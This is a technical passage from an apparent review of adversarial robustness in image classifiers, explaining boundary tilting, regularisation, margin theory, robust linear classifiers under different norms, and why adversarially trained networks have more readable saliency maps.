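In Tanay and Griffin's example, $v=1$ and $v_z=10^{-6}$, and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle, which is from 9° to 81°. The tangents of these angles are 0.158 and 6.31. Multiplying them by $\sqrt{v_z/v}=0.001$ and taking arctangents gives about 0.00016 and 0.00631. The difference divided by $\pi$ is 0.002, so only 0.2% of the labels change.

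We can write an image as $(a,e)$, where $a$ is its component along the useful direction and $e$ is its component along $z$. The classifier labels it by the sign of $a+e\tan\theta$. Since $e$ is typically about 0.001, even $\tan\theta=6.31$ changes the labels of only those images with $a$ within roughly 0.006 of zero. But the margin shrinks for nearly all images. When $e$ is negligible, the margin is $|a|\cos\theta$, which falls from $0.99|a|$ to $0.16|a|$. A tilt to 89° would still change only 1.8% of the labels, but would reduce the margin to less than 2% of $|a|$. If $v_z$ is exactly zero, a tilt short of a right angle changes no labels.

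The saliency map of a linear classifier is its weight vector, and at a tilt of 81° about 98% of that vector's squared length lies along $z$. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the directions of low variance are mostly fine-grained patterns. A strongly tilted classifier's map would therefore look like noise, and measuring its accuracy on ordinary images would not reveal this.

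### What regularisation does to the angle

Tanay and Griffin classify adversarial examples by whether the tilt behind them buys any accuracy:

- Type 0 affects even the nearest-centroid classifier, because real classes are not mirror images of each other.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that deviate from the nearest-centroid classifier no further than the most accurate linear classifier does. Some fragility is then the price of a lower error rate.
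- Type 2 affects classifiers that deviate further than that. Some other classifier is at least as accurate and less tilted.

They expected type 2 to come from overfitting, and tested this with SVMs on the 3s and 7s of MNIST. A soft-margin SVM tolerates some training images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. A parameter $C$ sets the penalty for each violation, so a low $C$ means strong regularisation. As they raised $C$ from $10^{-5}$ to 10 in seven steps, the deviation angle grew from about 4° to 83° (0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle). By the formula for the average distance, the average margin fell to about an eighth of its initial value.

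At the strongest regularisation, the weight vector looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. As regularisation weakened, it took on other smooth patterns, and at the three weakest settings it looked like random noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate value, $C=10^{-2}$. With weaker regularisation than this, training error approached zero and test error rose, so the noisy weight vectors belonged to overfitted classifiers.

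Tanay and Griffin grouped the directions perpendicular to the difference of the means by how much the training digits vary along them, and measured the classifier's weight in each group. At the best regularisation setting, the weight in each group was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the data along those directions. With weaker regularisation, more of the weight was in directions of low variance. None was in directions of zero variance, because a direction along which the training images do not differ cannot help to separate them.

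The follow-up explains why a penalty on the size of the weights has this effect. A linear classifier's score is $\|w\|$ times the signed distance to the boundary, so $\|w\|$ sets the scale on which the loss sees those distances. With a large $\|w\|$, only misclassified images contribute noticeably, and training reduces their error by any tilt available. With a small $\|w\|$, the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, and its average over the training set is approximately

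$$\ln 2 - \tfrac12\,\|w\|\,\bar d.$$

Minimising this maximises the average distance $\bar d$, and the maximum is at $\delta=0$. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) uses the same scaling argument to conclude that, for linear models, weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) is a sounder method than adversarial training, which it finds suitable only for small perturbations.

The penalty works only if it acts on pixel values. Tanay and Griffin repeated the experiment after whitening the data, which rescales it to have the same variance in every direction. They chose $C$ for the best accuracy and reached a test error of 1.5%, slightly better than without whitening. Yet the weight vector, converted back to pixels, was perpendicular to the difference of the means to within rounding, and perturbations of length about $10^{-18}$ changed the label. This happened because whitening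 divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so a modest weight on a whitened coordinate of tiny variance corresponds to an enormous weight on the pixels, which the penalty does not include. The figure of $10^{-18}$ is partly an artefact, since rounding errors had given some flat directions a trace of variance. But standardising each pixel separately, a much milder step, also produced an angle between the weight vector and the difference of the means of 0.95 of a right angle, with a test error of 1.2%. So a strongly tilted boundary can still have good test accuracy, and a penalty on the later layers of a deep network may fail to prevent tilt because those layers do not operate on pixels.

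### The smallest margin and the average margin

Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the half-noise toy images with pure noise but kept their labels. No classifier can beat chance on the pure-noise images, so the expected error is at least 2.5%. A soft-margin SVM misclassified 2.2% of the training images and deviated from the difference of the means by 0.032 of a right angle. Among the planes that classify every training image correctly, a hard-margin SVM chooses the one farthest from its nearest training image. It deviated by 0.97 of a right angle, and its adversarial perturbations were barely visible, high-frequency noise, like those that fool deep networks.

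The hard-margin SVM is awkward for the margin view because it has the largest minimum margin of any linear classifier that separates the training set, yet its gradient is noise. Its small average margin explains why. The cosine of the deviation angle drops from 0.999 for the soft-margin SVM to 0.047 for the hard-margin SVM, so the average distance to the boundary shrinks about twentyfold. A clean image that was 35 away from the soft-margin boundary is typically less than 2 away from the hard-margin one. Tanay and Griffin write that maximising the minimal separation "results in a very small average separation".

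The margin identity still holds, because it relates the margin and the gradient at a single image. But readable gradients don't follow from maximising the margin if that margin is the smallest in the training set. A handful of meaningless images can determine the smallest margin, and maximising it can then reduce the margins at other images. Adversarial training minimises an average of worst-case losses, so it can leave the loss high on a few such images, as a soft-margin SVM does. A network with enough capacity may still learn to fit them.

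### Tilt in deep networks

A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so the boundary-tilting idea needs a local version before it can explain saliency maps. Kim, Seo and Jeon proposed one in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions of low variance. Because the loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, removing this tilt would make the gradient point along directions in which images do vary, and a person could recognise what it shows.

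They tested this in two dimensions by training a small ReLU network on 3,000 points from each of two elongated Gaussian clouds. After normal training, the boundary tilted along the thin direction of the clouds, and attacks pushed points into regions with no data. Adversarial training reduced the tilt somewhat with a budget of 0.25 and further with a budget of 0.5, at which point attacks moved points towards the other cloud. The test shows that the mechanism can operate in a nonlinear network, but the data were chosen to have one obvious thin direction.

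To tell whether perturbing a real image had moved it out of the region where images lie, Kim and colleagues trained a VAE-GAN on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). A VAE-GAN is a generative network that compresses an image into a short code and decodes it again. They measured the Euclidean distance between each image and its reconstruction. On all three datasets, this distance was smaller for adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks than for those made for ordinary networks, and a larger training budget reduced it further.

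The conjecture depends only on the variance of the data in each direction, not on the generative model, which is used here only to score perturbations. But each MNIST or Fashion-MNIST code has only ten numbers and cannot reproduce fine noise, so a smooth perturbation may score better than a grainy one whether or not it resembles a digit.

The perturbations were also large, with lengths of up to 12, while the networks had trained against perturbations no longer than 4 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, a perturbation of length 12 changes each pixel by a fifth of the range from black to white. After a 40-step search over that distance, an image may look natural because of the whole path, so the measurement is only indirect evidence about the gradient at the original image.

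The local version also brings the tilting view close to the rival manifold accounts. Around a given photograph, the directions in which similar images hardly vary are those that lead off the data manifold. An untilted boundary would therefore have a gradient that runs along the manifold, as the manifold accounts also predict. The tilting view explains this by the boundary having moved away from the data, and doesn't require the network to have learned which images are probable.

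### Measurements of where deep boundaries lie

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary while allowing changes only within a narrow band of spatial frequencies. Photographs vary a great deal at low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, and little at high ones. A boundary that leans along directions of low variance should therefore be close at high frequencies. Ordinary networks on MNIST and ImageNet showed the opposite, with short distances at low frequencies and long ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the distances were fairly even across frequencies. But adversarial training increased the distance most at high frequencies on all three datasets, as the conjecture would suggest.

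The first result is evidence against a boundary that tilts mainly along a few high-frequency directions, but it does not rule out tilt altogether. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it within a frequency band equals the full distance divided by the length of the unit gradient's projection onto that band. A long distance within one narrow band therefore means that the band contributes little to the gradient. But an image has many more high-frequency directions than low-frequency ones, and small contributions from thousands of them can still make up most of the gradient and make it look noisy.

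Newer measurements show that the linear picture leaves out a lot. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the closest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the closest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. If the scores for the ten classes were linear and pixel values had no limits, this search would find the boundary in at most nine directions. In the ResNets it kept finding the boundary, and the distance grew only slowly. The perturbations remained hard to see beyond the fiftieth direction in the normally trained network, but became noticeable at about the twentieth in the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter.

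The boundary of an ordinary network comes close to an image in many directions, so a single deviation angle cannot describe it. Paiton and colleagues did not measure how much the data vary along the directions they found, and left the connection with overfitting to future work.

### Why trained boundaries lie near the data

Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting and proposed regularisation as a remedy. In the follow-up they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.0001. The test error fell from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the perturbations needed to change a label became larger and more visually meaningful. They added that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier had less success penalising the absolute size of the first layer's weights. A coefficient of 0.0025 left their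 network with over 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

A boundary can also lie close to the data with no overfitting at all. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, considered data confined to a linear subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions empty. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of training inputs to the first-layer weights. It therefore never changes the part of those weights that is perpendicular to the subspace, which keeps its random starting values. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at an input, the part of the gradient that leaves the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

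$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

This is 0.35 when half the units are active and half the dimensions are empty. An input with coordinates of ordinary size has a length of about $\sqrt d$, while the score of the least confident training images grows no faster than a power of $\log d$. A step off the subspace that is tiny compared with the input's length would therefore cancel that score. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, when the empty dimensions far outnumber the hidden units, a step in one fixed direction off the subspace can flip the label of any input in the subspace. The length of the step depends on the input's score.

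This noise is left over from initialisation, so removing it doesn't require adversarial training. Smaller starting weights reduce it in proportion, and weight decay shrinks it by a constant factor at every step. In experiments on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, starting the first layer from smaller weights moved the boundary farther from the data in directions off the subspace but hardly changed its distance within the subspace.

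An SVM can't tilt in this way, because its weight vector is a combination of training images. Convolutional networks may not tilt this way either. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a network on the result, its decision boundary was far from the images along the removed directions. This may be because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, so training on the remaining frequencies also changes the response to the removed ones.

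One might hope that ordinary training would eventually push the boundary away from the data by itself, since gradient descent tends to increase the margin after it has classified every training point correctly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that this can take impractically long even in a minimal case. Their network has one input and two ReLU units,

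$$\Phi(x) = \max(0,\,w_1x+b_1) - \max(0,\,w_2x+b_2),$$

and the training set consists of the points $-1$ and $1$ with opposite labels. The best boundary is at 0, where the smallest margin is 1. For almost every starting point that already classifies both correctly with a loss below 0.5, gradient descent does approach this optimum. After $t$ steps, however, the margin still falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to $1/\ln t$, up to constant factors.

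The proof follows the position of the boundary,

$$x^\star = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

Each unit soon responds to only one of the two points. The numerator then settles at a constant that depends on the starting values. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$, because the exponential loss makes every update proportional to $e^{-\text{score}}$, so the updates shrink as the scores rise. Halving the remaining shortfall therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

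We can work out an example from their update rules, starting with $w_1=2.85$, $w_2=-0.25$, no biases and a step size of 0.05. The boundary begins at 0, where it should be, and training first moves it away. The margin is about 0.79 after 500 steps, 0.90 after a million and 0.93 after a billion.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better, since the same slow dynamics can arise in a part of them, which is plausible but not proved. The margin shortfall in their result is also modest compared with the gap between ordinary and robust ImageNet networks, whose typical margins differ by a factor of about 30. The theorem shows that ordinary training can nearly stop improving the margin before it is optimal, but it does not show that the missing margin takes the form of tilt, because with a single input dimension the boundary is a point and cannot tilt. The theorem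 also concerns the smallest margin over the training points, which was the wrong quantity to maximise on the corrupted toy images.

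## Linear models: where the robust weight vector points, and how the choice of distance changes it

Tilt is sometimes useful, because a direction in which the data hardly vary can carry information about the class that an accurate classifier should use. The simplest example is two Gaussian classes. A linear classifier's weight vector is its saliency map, so solving for the most robust weight vector also gives us the robust map. The solution depends on how we measure the size of a perturbation.

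### The robust classifier for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common, with labels $y=\pm1$, and images of class $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier returns the sign of $w^\top x$. The signed score $y\,w^\top x$ is then normal with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, so the error rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

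where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is lowest at $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, this divides each coordinate of $\mu$ by its variance, so a coordinate with a tiny variance can get an enormous weight.

Now let an adversary move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$. The worst step runs along the weight vector and lowers the signed score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The error under attack is

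$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

To minimise it, we hold the denominator fixed and maximise the numerator with a Lagrange multiplier. The length of $w$ doesn't affect any label, so we can choose the length that makes the multiplier equal to one. The condition for the optimum is then $\mu-\varepsilon w/\|w\|=\Sigma w$, or

$$w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|}.$$

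Here $\lambda$ depends on $w$, but substituting one equation into the other gives $\varepsilon=\lambda\,\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu\|$. The right-hand side rises steadily from 0 to $\|\mu\|$ as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to infinity, so every budget below $\|\mu\|$ has exactly one $\lambda$, and a larger budget means a larger $\lambda$. With a budget of $\|\mu\|$, the adversary can shift both classes onto the same distribution, and no classifier beats chance. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every variance, $\Sigma$ hardly matters and $w$ is nearly proportional to $\mu$, as in the nearest-centroid classifier.

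*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that no classifier of any kind does better against the adversary in this problem than the best linear one. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends the result to classes of unequal size and gives the robust weights as $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\varepsilon z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the adversary's direction. So the robust classifier is the most accurate classifier for a problem in which the adversary has already moved the two class means towards each other.

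Raising $\lambda$ never turns $w$ away from $\mu$. The robust classifier multiplies the component of $\mu$ along the $i$-th principal axis of the data by $1/(v_i+\lambda)$, where $v_i$ is the variance along that axis. As $\lambda$ grows, these factors become more nearly equal, so the deviation angle shrinks, or stays the same if $\mu$ lies along directions of equal variance. As the angle shrinks, the average margin grows.

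In a linear model of Gaussian data, robustness changes the direction of the weight vector, and therefore the saliency map, only if the data vary more in some directions than in others. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the variance is the same in every direction, the accurate and robust classifiers are identical for balanced classes. For unbalanced classes, they differ only in their threshold, which doesn't affect the saliency map.

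### A worked example

In one example, $\mu=(1,\,0.1)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.0001. The first coordinate has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the classes overlap heavily along it. The second has class means of only ±0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so each mean is ten standard deviations from zero. The first coordinate is like a visible shape that varies a lot from image to image, and the second is like a faint texture that is nearly constant within each class.

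| Budget $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Weight vector | Angle to $\mu$ | Mean margin | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 1000) | 84° | 0.10 | below $10^{-23}$ | – |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | (1, 500) | 84° | 0.10 | below $10^{-23}$ | about $10^{-7}$ |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | (0.99, 9.9) | 79° | 0.20 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.14 | 0.1 | (0.91, 1.0) | 42° | 0.75 | 13% | 18% |
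| 0.51 | 1 | (0.5, 0.1) | 6° | 1.0 | 15% | 31% |

The accurate classifier almost never errs, and its map shows almost only the texture. Its margins are about 0.10 ± 0.01, so an adversary with a budget of 0.51 can flip the label of almost every image. The robust classifier for that budget has a mean margin ten times as large, and its map is close to the difference of the means, but it misclassifies 15% of the images even without an attack.

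Up to a budget of 0.05, the weight vector hardly turns, because the adversary can't cancel the texture. It becomes able to near 0.10, and the angle falls from 79° to 42° between 0.10 and 0.14. So even in a linear model, the saliency map need not become steadily more legible as the budget grows.

This is Tanay and Griffin's type 1, since the tilt towards the texture buys accuracy.

### The gradient-alignment theorem

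In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found strong evidence that photographs contain such useful but faint patterns. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave the image that class as its label, which looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on normal test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, they chose the new label by a fixed rule from the old one, so the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong class, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

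The perturbations must therefore carry information about the real classes. Because they come from an ordinary network's gradients, some of what looks like noise in those gradients is signal. The rest may still be noise, since Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples, constructed by Nakkiran, that exploit no useful pattern.

Their theoretical model uses the same two Gaussian classes, but they fit it differently. Instead of minimising the error rate, they estimate the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood while an adversary perturbs the data within a Euclidean limit. The estimated mean stays correct, and each variance $v$ becomes

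$$\tfrac12 v+\eta+\sqrt{\eta v+\tfrac14 v^2},$$

where $\eta$ grows with the budget. A variance close to zero becomes about $\eta$, and a large one becomes about $v+2\eta$. The result resembles $\Sigma+\lambda I$ without being identical to it. The theorem holds for budgets up to some limit, and for a slightly relaxed problem that approaches the original one as the dimension grows.

From this they derive a theorem about gradients. Consider the cosine between the classifier's gradient and $\mu$, and take the worst case over all possible $\mu$. The theorem states that this worst-case cosine is higher for the robust classifier than for the standard one. The proof uses the fact that the smallest possible cosine between $\mu$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ is

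$$\frac{2\sqrt\kappa}{1+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Robust estimation lowers this ratio. In the worked example $\kappa$ is 10,000, so the worst-case cosine is 0.02. Adding $\lambda=1$ to both variances brings $\kappa$ down to 2 and raises the worst case to 0.94.

The theorem compares only worst cases, so it doesn't determine what happens for a particular pair of classes. The classifier $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu$ has a stronger property, which is that its alignment with $\mu$ never decreases as $\lambda$ increases, whatever $\mu$ is.

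### Weight decay and the span of the training images

Another linear argument for legible maps doesn't assume Gaussian data. Suppose we train a linear classifier with a penalty on $\|w\|^2$. Any weight vector splits into a part inside the span of the training images (the set of all their weighted sums) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part changes no training score but adds to the penalty, so the best weight vector has no such part and is a weighted sum of training images. This is the representer theorem. The same reasoning applies to adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations, because the worst-case loss depends on $w$ only through the training scores and $\|w\|$.

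The fact that the map is a weighted sum of images does little to explain why it resembles them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 coordinates each, so their weighted sums almost certainly include every possible picture, including noise. Even with few images, large positive and negative weights can cancel everything legible, as in Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin SVM.

The penalty also affects the direction of the weights within the span. For the two Gaussian classes, minimising the squared error $(w^\top x-y)^2$ plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$ gives the equation $(\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top+\lambda I)\,w=\mu$. The term $\mu\mu^\top w$ is a multiple of $\mu$, so $w$ again points along $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu$. In this model, weight decay and Euclidean robustness therefore produce the same family of saliency maps.

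This equivalence doesn't hold for deep networks. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images with a range of weight-decay strengths, and none became robust to their attacks. As with the whitened digits, the penalty applies mostly to weights that don't act on pixels.

### Other distances

So far the adversary's limit has been Euclidean. For any other norm, the largest drop in a linear score that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can cause is $\varepsilon\|z\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, and the reverse also holds. The margin of a bias-free linear classifier is therefore

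$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|_*}.$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the denominator is $\|z\|_1$, so the fraction is a signed average of the input's coordinates, weighted by the entries of $z$. It is largest when all the weight is on the coordinate with the largest absolute value, so the best map has a single nonzero pixel, or a few if several tie. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, where the adversary has a fixed total change to distribute, the denominator is the largest absolute value in $z$. Giving every pixel a weight of that size doesn't increase the denominator, so the best map is the sign pattern of the input.

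The second column below gives the best weights for the single input $(3,4)$, and the last column gives the robust weights for the two Gaussian classes from the worked example at a budget of 0.51.

| Limit on the perturbation | Best weights for $x=(3,4)$ | Margin in that norm | Robust weights for the Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.5, 0.1) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | (0, 1) | 4 | (0.49, 0) |
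| $\ell_1$ | (1, 1) | 7 | (0.59, 0.59) |

When $\Sigma$ is diagonal, the Gaussian weights for $\ell_\infty$ are found by moving each coordinate of $\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero, and then dividing by that coordinate's variance. Dobriban and colleagues derive this soft-thresholding of the mean for equal variances. A coordinate whose class means lie within $\varepsilon$ of zero gets zero weight, however reliable it is. The Euclidean classifier keeps a small weight on the texture, but the $\ell_\infty$ classifier gives it none.

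If black is zero, the largest coordinates of a single photograph are its brightest pixels, so the best $\ell_\infty$ map for one image may be of little interest. With two classes, the weight goes instead to the pixels where the class means differ most. The representer theorem fails for $\ell_\infty$, so a robust map can be sparse without being a combination of images. For example, the best weight vector for the single image $(3,4)$ is $(0,1)$, which isn't a multiple of that image.

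### From sparse weights to sparse gradients

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how sparse weights arise during training. For a linear classifier with a loss $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation turns the loss into

$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,w^\top x\big).$$

They measure a feature's strength by the average of $y\,x_i$ after centring, which is $\mu_i$ in the Gaussian model. For a group of features that are independent of the rest given the label, they prove that if the group's strength is below $\varepsilon$, an average step of gradient descent shrinks its weights by an amount at least proportional to the shortfall. This is the soft-thresholding rule as it appears during training. The independence assumption fits neighbouring pixels poorly, and the theorem describes a single step, not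 the final weights.

In a deep network the gradient is no longer a weight vector, but the dual norm still appears. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, replace the hard limit on the perturbation $\delta$ with a general cost $h(\delta)$. If we approximate the loss by its tangent at $x$, the adversary's best result is

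$$\max_\delta\big\{L+\langle\delta,\nabla_xL\rangle-h(\delta)\big\}=L+h^\star(\nabla_xL),$$

where $h^\star$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$, defined as the largest value of $\langle\delta,z\rangle-h(\delta)$ over all $\delta$. Choosing the adversary's cost therefore amounts to choosing a penalty on the saliency map. An $\ell_\infty$ limit gives $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_1$, which favours a few bright pixels. A Euclidean limit on the change within each patch of the image gives the sum of the patches' gradient lengths, which favours a few bright patches. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, the tangent approximation is off by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ for perturbations of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$.

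Lunk and colleagues go beyond the tangent approximation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the number of training images and hidden units go to infinity while the budget and the weight decay go to zero at matched rates. The trained networks then converge, along a subsequence, to a classifier $f$ that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, the lowest value of

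$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,p(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f].$$

Here $p$ is the density of the images, and $[f]$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network, possibly infinitely wide, that computes $f$. With an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the integral is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. For a linear $f$, the sum reduces to $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, which is known to promote sparse weights.

The theorem concerns a variant of adversarial training that equals the standard form only for special losses. It also describes a choice among equally good classifiers. In the Gaussian example, the most accurate direction is unique, so a vanishing budget would leave the fragile map unchanged, and only a budget large enough to reduce accuracy could improve it.

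### Measurements of sparsity in trained networks

Most of these experiments measure sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all entries of a map have equal magnitude and approaches 1 if a single entry dominates. Multiplying the map by a constant doesn't change the index, so a smaller gradient alone doesn't make a map score as sparser. For comparison, independent Gaussian noise has a Gini index of 0.41.

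Chalasani and colleagues applied the index to integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the input and multiplies the result by the input. On CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training raised the index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while an $\ell_1$ penalty on the network's weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and the penalty raised it by 0.004. But for logistic regression on two tabular datasets, the penalty did about as well as adversarial training. The linear theory implies this, because the weights are the gradient in logistic regression but not in a deep network.

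Newer results for plain gradients show a change in the same direction, but its size varies. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that $\ell_\infty$ training with a budget of a tenth of the pixel range raised the Gini index from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the budget was only 1/255 and the index rose from 0.51 to 0.53.

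Gong and colleagues compared different ways of measuring perturbation size on ImageNette. The standard network had a Gini index of 0.47. At a similar accuracy of about 84%, the network trained against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary reached 0.62 and the one trained against the patch-wise adversary reached 0.53, which is the order the duality predicts. In an experiment on bird photographs, they penalized perturbations less wherever bird experts had not looked. The overlap between the brightest 5% of the saliency map and of the experts' gaze map rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. They also reversed the perturbation at the pixels the experts had looked at, a step that contributed to this result but that the theory doesn't cover.

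Their results also show the limits of the tangent argument. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, training with multi-step attacks gave less sparse maps than training with single-step attacks, even though the stronger attack should enforce robustness better. Adding the gradient penalty directly to the loss produced no structured maps, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained readable gradients with such a penalty, so the penalty doesn't always fail.

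The most direct test of the theory is to change only the norm. Lunk and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using Hoyer sparsity, another scale-invariant measure that runs from 0 to 1. Training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations increased sparsity, more so at larger budgets. Training against Euclidean perturbations also made the networks robust and changed the $\ell_1$ norm of their gradients, but sparsity did not increase and even fell somewhat at larger budgets. In a two-dimensional problem with a square region where both labels were equally likely, $\ell_\infty$ training produced boundaries with stretches parallel to the axes, while Euclidean training produced roughly diagonal ones. This fits an earlier observation in the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) that maps from Euclidean training were better at emphasising important features, and maps from $\ell_\infty$ training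 at identifying unimportant ones.

The gradients are sparse only in a relative sense. Lunk and colleagues found very few gradient entries that were exactly zero in ImageNet networks trained with a small $\ell_\infty$ budget. When they trained one-hidden-layer networks, the kind their theorem describes, to tell frogs from ships, adversarial training raised Hoyer sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20. Independent Gaussian noise of the same dimension has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21, so sparsity alone can't explain why robust maps are readable. None of these experiments used an $\ell_1$ adversary, so the predicted sign pattern remains untested.

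### Why the score alone does not predict this

The score of the data distribution depends only on the images. For the Gaussian classes, the score within class $y$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(x-y\mu)$, and the two classes' scores differ by $2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This is the direction of the accurate but fragile classifier, whose map shows the texture, so a classifier that followed the exact class scores would not have the robust classifier's map.

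Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda$ to every pixel changes $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma+\lambda I$. The difference of the scores then becomes $2(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu$, which, at the right noise level, has exactly the direction of the weight vector of a classifier robust to Euclidean perturbations. Diffusion models also estimate the scores of noisy images. For Gaussian data and a Euclidean adversary, the score and margin explanations therefore predict the same saliency map at that noise level, so we can't use this case to decide between them.

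The other two norms can distinguish the score-based account from the margin account. The images and their score at every noise level are the same in all three rows of the table of norms, but the robust weights point along $(1,\,0.2)$, $(1,\,0)$ and $(1,\,1)$. The $\ell_\infty$ limit sets the texture's weight to exactly zero, which no finite amount of independent pixel noise would do. An account based on the score therefore needs an additional assumption about how training measures perturbations, whereas in the margin account the difference follows from the dual norm. The sparsity gap that Lunk and colleagues measured between networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images is a small example of this difference in deep networks.

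## The Lipschitz view: the gradient as the direction to the nearest boundary point

If a linear classifier's weight vector has length one, its score at an image is the distance to the decision boundary, with the sign showing which side the image is on. Its gradient lies along the shortest path to the boundary. The Lipschitz view extends this property to deep networks. If the gradient at a photograph of a cat lies along the shortest path to "dog", it should show what would have to change in the photograph, and a person may be able to recognise that change.

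### Scores that guarantee a margin

A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves:

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\|x-z\|\quad\text{for all }x,z.$$

Suppose the sign of $f$ gives the label. The score is zero at every boundary point $z$, so $|f(x)|\le\|x-z\|$. Taking $z$ to be the nearest boundary point gives $\rho(x)\ge|f(x)|$.

The score is thus a guaranteed minimum margin, called a certificate, and takes one pass through the network to compute. The certificate can't overestimate the true margin, because the limit on the slope holds everywhere, whereas the linearised margin can because it uses the slope at a single image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that with many classes, if the score vector is 1-Lipschitz as a whole, the certificate is the top score's lead over the second-highest score divided by $\sqrt2$.

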